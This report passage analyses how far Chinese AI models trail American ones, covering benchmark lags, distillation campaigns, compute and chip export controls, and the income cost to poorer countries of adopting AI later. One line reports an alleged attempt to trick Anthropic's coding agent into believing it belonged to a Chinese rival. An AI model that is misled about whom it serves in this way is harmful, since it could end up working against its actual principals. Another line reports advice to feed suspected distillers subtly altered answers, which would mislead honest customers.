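| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4 | 5 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and more than a year later no Chinese model had matched it. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1 only five weeks after the first American model to outscore it, OpenAI's o1. By late 2025 the lag had grown again to seven months, and it has since shrunk.

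The scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 157.3, with a 90 per cent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The bottom of that range would put it about seven months behind and the top about three.

The last two columns often rank models differently. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind but only 3 points below the best American model, because the frontier had barely moved in the year after GPT-4. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so Kimi K2.6 was 8 points below even though it was only 5 months behind.

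The table also shows each follower's lag on the day of a release, when the lag is smallest. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was seven months. The lag grows by a month every month until a follower releases something better, then drops, so estimates made a few weeks apart can differ by several months.

To avoid this problem, Epoch AI averaged the lag between open and closed models over every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, but this method favours the follower, because it counts an open model as caught up if it has at least a 5 per cent chance of being better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. This stricter figure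 fits the scores better, since open models were 8 points behind on average and the frontier, advancing at 14 points a year, takes nearly seven months to gain that much.

### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far a model trails the leaders vary with the tests used. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models from spring 2026, are the best examples because several organisations tested both.

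| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2 months | 3 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI index | 8.5 months | 7 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag use the "Intelligence Index", which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb, used the index to match each new open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score. The lag measured this way peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's scores put the same model only three months behind, so the two indices give different lags for the past as well as the present.

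The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had previously estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading models, using nine benchmarks that covered software, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and hacking. Developers could not have trained on two of the nine, because CAISI built one and the other's questions are not fully public.

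CAISI uses item response theory, a method from human examinations, to combine its results. The method assumes that every model has an ability and every task a difficulty, and estimates both from which models solved which tasks. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. However, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the data on people for which the method was designed.

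*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures only hacking ability, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each and longer attacks on simulated company networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as models released four months before it, but on the main network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

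News reports often give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, as finding that the gap in scores fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March. Readers cannot convert these percentages into months unless they know how fast scores are rising. The percentages also shrink as both models approach full marks. If one model solves 90 per cent of the tasks and another solves 95, their scores differ by about 5 per cent, but the weaker model fails twice as often.

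### While AI took over more of the research

METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. If that acceleration were already leaving followers further behind, their lag, measured in time, should have grown since then.

Most measurements show the lag shrinking. On Epoch AI's index, the lag at release fell from seven months in November 2025 to four in July 2026. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026. After Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the lag at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine.

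One exception is Epoch AI's average lag between open and closed models, which was slightly longer in early 2026 than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025, though that average stops before Kimi K3. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Most of the detailed comparisons end in July or August, so they can't show whether this has begun.

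Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than its general scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, which the best American models did about 20 times. UK AISI had seen an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared, and Kimi K3 had not matched it three months later.

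In Gan's simulation, followers' time lag fell even as the capability gap widened, so a steady or shrinking lag does not rule out feedback in AI research. The measurements are still evidence against the stronger claim that automated research had already begun to lengthen followers' lag by mid-2026.

### Catching up where they are weakest

If followers are catching up, individual developers should improve most where they are furthest behind. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64 per cent of the time.

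Raman and colleagues analysed ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For the 12 developers with enough releases, they compared how far a developer trailed the best rival in a category with how much its next model improved there. For every 10 points further behind, the next model improved by an extra 4.8 points on average. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Random swings in the ratings could produce a similar pattern, but the result held when they checked for this.

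The coefficient is weaker evidence of overall catch-up than it seems, because the calculation accounts for each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category. It mainly shows that developers improve faster when they are further behind than usual. This is closer to conditional convergence among countries, which can leave a permanent gap.

Raman and colleagues' figures for the whole leaderboard are more direct evidence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 per cent and to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Part of this may be because more developers now compete, which puts more models near the top. Voters may also find it harder to tell two good answers apart.

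More important for the future, they prove that the gaps close completely if developers direct their improvements at the areas where they trail and if further investment brings diminishing returns. Self-sustaining acceleration would break the second condition. The leaderboard could therefore keep getting more crowded while AI research has diminishing returns, and stop getting more crowded once it no longer does.

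### Better methods or more chips

How long a lead lasts also depends on what produces it. A rival can eventually learn a better method, but it has to buy or build its own chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of methods and chips. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

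One study split each model's result into four parts: the compute used to train it, methods known across the field at the time, the developer's own lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and anything specific to that model. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50 to about 69 per cent.

Across all the models, compute explained 32 per cent of the differences in performance and the developer's own methods explained 14 per cent. Nearly half was specific to the individual model. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, which does not fit well with the idea of a single secret recipe.

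At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The training compute of the best model in the data rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Scores rise with the logarithm of compute, so the increase in compute contributed about four times as much as shared methods.

That comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. The earliest "frontier" model in the calculation is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available and better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 26 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. Measured from GPT-4, compute grew only roughly 190-fold, but that growth would still have contributed more than twice as much as shared methods. The data also end before most reasoning models came out.

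Methods matter much more to a follower that wants to match an existing model. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. Later models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released six months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh as much training compute and scored less than 2 points lower, though Epoch's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative.

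Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without growing access to compute. Suppose a leader has seven times as much compute as a follower and then stops adding more. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the follower reaches the leader's original level in about 21 months with the chips it already has. If both instead triple their compute every year and use equally good methods, the follower stays about 11 months behind. The lag keeps growing only if the leader adds chips faster than the follower.

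Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has received roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, and all other countries together have received about 18 per cent of the world's total since 2022. The ratio between the United States and China may be rising. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as "large and growing".

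Chinese developers also have trouble using and paying for compute. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic AI chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that start-ups are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba, by contrast, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

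The measured lag is shorter than the 11 months that this ratio implies. National totals are a poor guide to the size of one training run, and Chinese developers may put more of their chips into a few models. They may also save compute by learning from American models. Or the tests may overstate Chinese models' abilities.

### What the scores miss

Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 100 per cent and GLM-5.2 at 98.6. On PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 42. An index that includes many easy tests therefore depends heavily on the few hard ones to show the gap between models.

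PortBench is also private, so nobody can train a model on its problems. Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

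A model distilled from a stronger one may have a similar weakness if it learns to answer familiar problems well without gaining the ability to solve new ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot. The contrast fits this explanation, but it would also arise if Moonshot chose benchmarks that suited its model or spent little effort on hacking.

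The third problem is that developers don't release everything they have. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected users. It scored 80 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public in late May 2026. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* says Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February. If so, the company's best public model was still clearly weaker than one it had been using for three months. The gap between public and restricted models was smaller for the United States as a whole, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was public by late April and came close to Mythos on PortBench.

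Counting from when each model was finished gives a different lag:

real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose a follower's model matches an American one released four months earlier. If the American developer held its finished model back for three months and the follower released its own after two weeks, the real lag is six and a half months. The commenter made a similar adjustment for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot probably released within a couple of weeks of finishing, and raised the estimated gap from under two months to about six.

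Changes in these delays can also create a false trend. If American developers started holding models back two months longer, the public lag would shrink by two months even though no follower had improved. Nobody outside the companies has a full record of when they finished their models, so longer delays could explain some of the narrowing in 2026.

Internal models matter more than public ones in judging whether a lead could become permanent. A laboratory can use its best model for research as soon as the model works, and a rival can't distil a model it can't access. If feedback from automated research began to increase one developer's lead, the gap between internal models would widen first, and public scores might not show it until months later.

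## How AI advances spread between countries, and attempts to stop them

Chinese developers stayed within months of American ones in 2026 with a fraction of their compute. Much of their progress came from their own work, but they also learn from American laboratories, sometimes openly and sometimes secretly. A follower can use a finished model at once, but the model soon goes out of date. A method lasts longer because the follower can apply it to its own models. The ability to do research is the most valuable, and it requires people or AI systems that can find new methods, plus the compute to test them.

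| Channel | What reaches the follower | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Methods | Immediately, though rebuilding the system takes months |
| Open-weight release | A finished model | The same day |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills | About two months in the fastest cases below |
| Hired researchers | Methods, including unpublished ones | When they change jobs |
| Espionage | Methods, or the model itself | Unpredictable |
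| Traded hardware | Compute for research | As fast as chips ship |
| Paid access | Research labour, while access lasts | The day the model goes on sale |

### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of a method spreading from one country to another. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. It kept the training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But it published a graph showing that answers improved with extra compute, and it named the general technique, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and the training rewards its successes. Other laboratories then knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

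DeepSeek released R1 four months later. By its own account, DeepSeek started with V3, a model it had already built, and trained it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Rewarding correct answers was enough to teach the model to reason at length, and DeepSeek used example answers to make its writing clearer. Forethought says R1 came from copying American training techniques and improving on them. DeepSeek published its method and the trained parameters, so other developers trying to catch up had much less to work out.

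OpenAI's secrecy therefore gained it only months. But DeepSeek could move this fast only because it already had its V3 model, skilled researchers and suitable chips. It used Nvidia's H800, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes as developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. A country with no such model, researchers or chips would have gained little from OpenAI's graph or DeepSeek's paper.

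American officials think DeepSeek had more help than that. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models since late 2024 to train R1 and V3. They also call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

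The agencies' list of source models doesn't fit the original R1 well. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only to improve later versions. The list also leaves out o1, the model that the original R1 nearly matched. DeepSeek may well have used GPT-4o, which is on the list and was available in time. But GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so training on its answers could not have helped R1 much with reasoning at length.

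### Learning from a rival's answers

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers because they can pay for a difficult answer once and train on it many times.

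Distillation can also be fast. The Shanghai paper appeared two months after OpenAI announced o1. The American agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, some of a leading model's skills reached a Chinese competitor in less than two months.

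However, a model trained only to imitate another model's answers has no obvious way to get far ahead of that model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also doesn't remove the need for compute.

The agencies name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say the six extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries to get around American developers' regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

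US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. The Chinese government encourages the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

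The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation probably accounts for some of the narrowing, but the public evidence does not show that it was the main cause. The amount of data is not enough to judge its effect. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3, but the Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 good answers worth using. A better test would be to cut off access and see whether Chinese progress slowed. Chinese models' weaker results on private tests are consistent with heavy distillation but could have other causes.

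The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the data less useful to a rival, but would also mislead any honest customer the company wrongly suspected.

### Renting research labour

A follower can also pay to use a leader's AI in its own work. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and refine MiniMax's software, and even tried to trick the agent into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

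Access to rented AI researchers matters more for a permanent lead than distillation does. The dominance argument assumes that the leader improves fastest because it has the best AI models for doing research. If a follower can rent those models, it can speed up its own research too. It will gain less than the leader, because it has fewer chips for experiments and the leader's staff may have been using the same model for months. The leader can also cut off access, but the follower keeps whatever the AI has already built.

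A developer can prevent both distillation and rented labour by restricting who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Lack of access to Mythos may partly explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking three months later. But one company's restrictions do little if a competitor sells a model that is almost as good, and anyone could pay to use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability.

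The US government has also tried to restrict access directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an official letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including those working legally in the United States, could access Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

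In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under US export control for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally removed the control on parameters in November 2026. No general rule of this kind remains, but the underlying law still allows the government to restrict such exports case by case.

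### What people carry

Britain's bans on the emigration of artisans failed partly because artisans carried so much knowledge in their heads, as AI researchers do. Papers often leave out which ideas failed, but a researcher who moves to a foreign laboratory knows, and can save the new employer months of experiments. Outsiders can rarely measure this effect because neither employer wants to discuss it.

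Spies can also steal documents. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files help a rival build its own systems, but a stolen copy of a leading model would help more, because the thief could use it for research immediately and the leader could not switch it off.

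### Chips that neither government wants to let through

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's most advanced, by considering sales case by case. It approved ten Chinese customers, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

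By then, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. It refused to approve large-scale imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, nearly as many AI chips as Nvidia had shipped to China in the first half of the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

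Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, because the export rules covered moving a chip across a border but not using one over the internet. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

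The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo from using advanced chips remotely. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant compute to such companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high.

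Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is only about 760 H200s by Nvidia's specifications. Several Chinese internet companies had recently bought about 10,000 H200s each.

It is too early to know whether the rule works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had already pointed out that chip controls rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either. The new rule requires companies to investigate their customers, so it still depends heavily on the honesty and competence of the companies that profit from the sale.

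### Do the controls preserve the lead?

The controls appear to have kept China short of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had fallen over time. This excludes smuggled chips, which by one estimate number more than 100,000, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the share since 2022 at 10 per cent, so the totals are very uncertain.

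In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to export controls, weaker Chinese chips and a lack of capital. Lifting the controls would therefore not eliminate the shortage.

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain, which would eventually put it beyond American control. The Chinese market has changed quickly, according to figures from the research firm IDC. Chinese chipmakers held 41 percent of the country's AI accelerator market in 2025 (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). In 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to 34 percent, while Huawei's reached 28 percent (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

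| AI chips shipped in China | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei's share | 20% | 28% |
| Share of all Chinese suppliers | 41% | At least 47% |
| Total chips | 4 million | About 2 million |

Before the US export controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, put the share at 95 per cent in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its main AI chips in 2025. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped that year, though its count may include other models.

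The last row of the table shows two million chips in six months, the same pace as in 2025, so Chinese chips have been replacing Nvidia's without adding to the total. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, but the leading American laboratories have been roughly tripling their chips each year. China is becoming less dependent on American suppliers, but it is probably not catching up in compute.

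Chip counts also don't show differences in quality. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that Huawei's chips were prone to defects and spread among many developers, which made large training runs difficult. US restrictions on chipmaking machines make these problems harder to fix.

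The controls may not be the main reason for China's push to make its own chips, either. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says only that they correlate with faster Chinese chip production. The Chinese government made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2015, seven years before the controls. But the controls almost certainly gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, because a company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to settle for Huawei's.

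Another criticism of the controls is that scarcity leads Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article that said they "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their efficient methods, and an American laboratory with more chips can use them too. Scarcity may therefore speed up the whole field without helping China catch up.

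The controls have preserved the American lead in compute better than the lead in AI models, where China's lag was shrinking in mid-2026. Without the controls, that lag might have been even shorter. But they have also made the lead in compute easier to lose later by pushing China to make its own chips, which the United States can't withhold. China will take longer to do so if the countries that make chipmaking machines keep refusing to sell it the best ones. Some US senators want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

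### Selling American AI to everyone else

While it restricts sales to China, the US government is trying to sell American AI to as many other countries as possible. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the aim as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the government's AI Action Plan supports open-weight models and the export of complete systems, from chips to software, to allies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) combines both aims in one sentence, promising to promote American technology worldwide and to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.)

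These policies are compatible if the United States can spread the use of AI without spreading the ability to do AI research. A foreign bank that pays for an American chatbot doesn't gain the ability to develop competing models. Foreign customers also help pay for new American data centres, and might otherwise buy from China.

The same chips and models can serve both local businesses and Chinese laboratories. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can rent its Nvidia chips to either. The November rule tries to solve this by waiving the licence requirement in the five risky countries for chips going to US-based companies, provided the shipper reports it. American cloud companies can therefore keep building there without a licence, while local ones have to apply for one. This gives the United States more control, but it also gives those countries a reason to look for another supplier.

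Open-weight models clearly conflict with attempts to stop AI advances from spreading, because once an American developer releases one, anyone can use it for research, including a Chinese laboratory. Technology also flows from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

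### What would have to close

To do AI research, a follower needs compute and either a method or a model to start from. To stop research ability from spreading, a leader would therefore have to cut off nearly all of the follower's compute, or block its access to every source of advanced methods and models at once.

Cutting off a follower's compute would mean stopping direct chip sales, smuggling and rental abroad, and preventing the follower from making its own chips. It is too late to prevent China from making them, since Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI chips in half a year. A cutoff might work against a country with no chip industry, as long as China didn't supply it.

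Closing every source of methods and models would be harder still. Every leading company would have to avoid selling access to its best AI systems for research, protect them from theft and stop its staff from taking methods elsewhere. Rivals could learn too much even from a graph in an announcement. The effort would also fail if any laboratory in the world released a comparable open-weight model, because nobody could recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

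Even complete closure would only slow Chinese laboratories' research, because they would keep what they already know. It would also be expensive, because American companies would lose sales that help pay for their chips. Governments would struggle to impose closure, but developers might adopt part of it voluntarily. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was dangerous, and if each new generation of AI were more dangerous than the last, the AI systems that are best at research might never be sold.

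## Countries without frontier AI research

Most countries have no laboratory that could compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek, and few are likely to build one. They will use AI developed elsewhere, as most of the world did with steam engines and computers. Their incomes will depend mainly on how soon their farms, factories and offices adopt AI and whether they ever use it as fully as the leading countries do.

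### What a ten-year delay would cost

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how much poorer countries would lose by starting late. His technical note on the same argument, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper and better, firms automate harder and harder tasks. The share of tasks done by machines, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain.

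output = (machines / *f*)^*f* × (labour / (1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

When machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by about a third, which matches Davidson's figure for a rich economy today. When machines do 90 per cent, doubling them raises output by 87 per cent. Once they do all the tasks, doubling them doubles output, and an economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. In Latham-Proença's central case, the leading economies, including China, take 15 years to reach that point, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 per cent a year.

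Poorer countries follow the same curve *D* years later:

*D* = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage measures how much more expensive machines are, relative to workers, in the poorer country than in the richer one. If they are ten times as expensive by this measure and machine costs halve every three years, firms in the poorer country automate each task about ten years later. Latham-Proença uses ten years as his central estimate of the delay. Recent digital technologies reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, and he adds a few years because Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries then use new technologies less intensively.

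He then compares two futures for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, one in which AI speeds up their growth at the same time as the leaders' and one in which it does so ten years later. The ratio of income without the delay to income with it grows for 25 years and then settles at *e*^(*BD*), where *B* is the extra annual growth from AI and *D* is the delay in years. With *B* at 0.16 and *D* at 10, the delay leaves incomes at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

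People in these countries would still be much richer than they are today. According to Latham-Proença's equations, their average income would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years with the delay, and to about $108,000 without it. With no boost from AI, it would reach only about $7,800.

| Change to the central case | Final income without the delay, as a multiple of income with it |
|---|---|
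| None | 5.0 |
| Delay of 5 years | 2.2 |
| Delay of 20 years | 24.5 |
| Machines take over three-quarters of the tasks people do now | 2.7 |
| Machines take over half of those tasks | 1.8 |
| Growth rises only to 5% a year | 1.3 |

The 5 per cent in the last row is what AI experts forecast for 2050 when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume rapid progress. The result therefore depends heavily on nearly full automation, including physical work. Latham-Proença concedes that his argument matters much less if AI automates only office work, because poor countries could then specialise in making physical goods for export.

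The delay also depends on how fast machines improve. If their costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the leaders' transition would take about seven and a half years and the delay would fall to five years, making the final multiple 2.2 instead of 5. In this model, a faster transition leaves a smaller final gap, as long as it doesn't also raise the growth rate at the end.

### Why poorer countries would automate later

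Latham-Proença gives four reasons for the delay. The first is that AI is better at mental work than physical work. Banking, law and software make up much of the American economy, while Mali depends more on farming and mining. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF study, estimates that current AI could do little in 77 per cent of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 45 per cent in Europe.

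Machines are also expensive, and businesses in poor countries pay higher interest rates. If AI made investment in rich countries more profitable, money would probably flow there and make borrowing elsewhere even more expensive.

Third, machines save less money where wages are low. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000. The example exaggerates the difference, because a worker in a poor country often gets less done. Clark found this in cotton mills, where low wages saved employers much less than they appeared to.

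A machine needs reliable electricity, internet access and managers who can reorganise a business around it. A Chinese car factory full of robots can easily add another, but Zambia would have to build the factory first.

Schindler and colleagues expect these obstacles to matter even if AI has only modest effects. They estimate that under current conditions, AI will raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2 per cent over ten years, compared with about 1 per cent in Europe. With faster adoption and better infrastructure, the gain could reach 2.1 per cent, and GDP could be about 4 per cent higher. These figures are far smaller than Latham-Proença's, but the main disagreement is over how much AI will raise growth at all.

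### Followers that never finish

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, read a draft of the Coefficient Giving essay and objected that follower countries in the past often never caught up. Mali has fallen much further behind Britain since 1800, and much of the world still doesn't have full use of electricity or computers.

Andersen added that the countries that did catch up usually began by using cheap labour to make goods for export, then reinvested their earnings in machines. Japan's cotton mills are an example. If robots can make shirts more cheaply than people in Ethiopia, countries may no longer be able to catch up this way.

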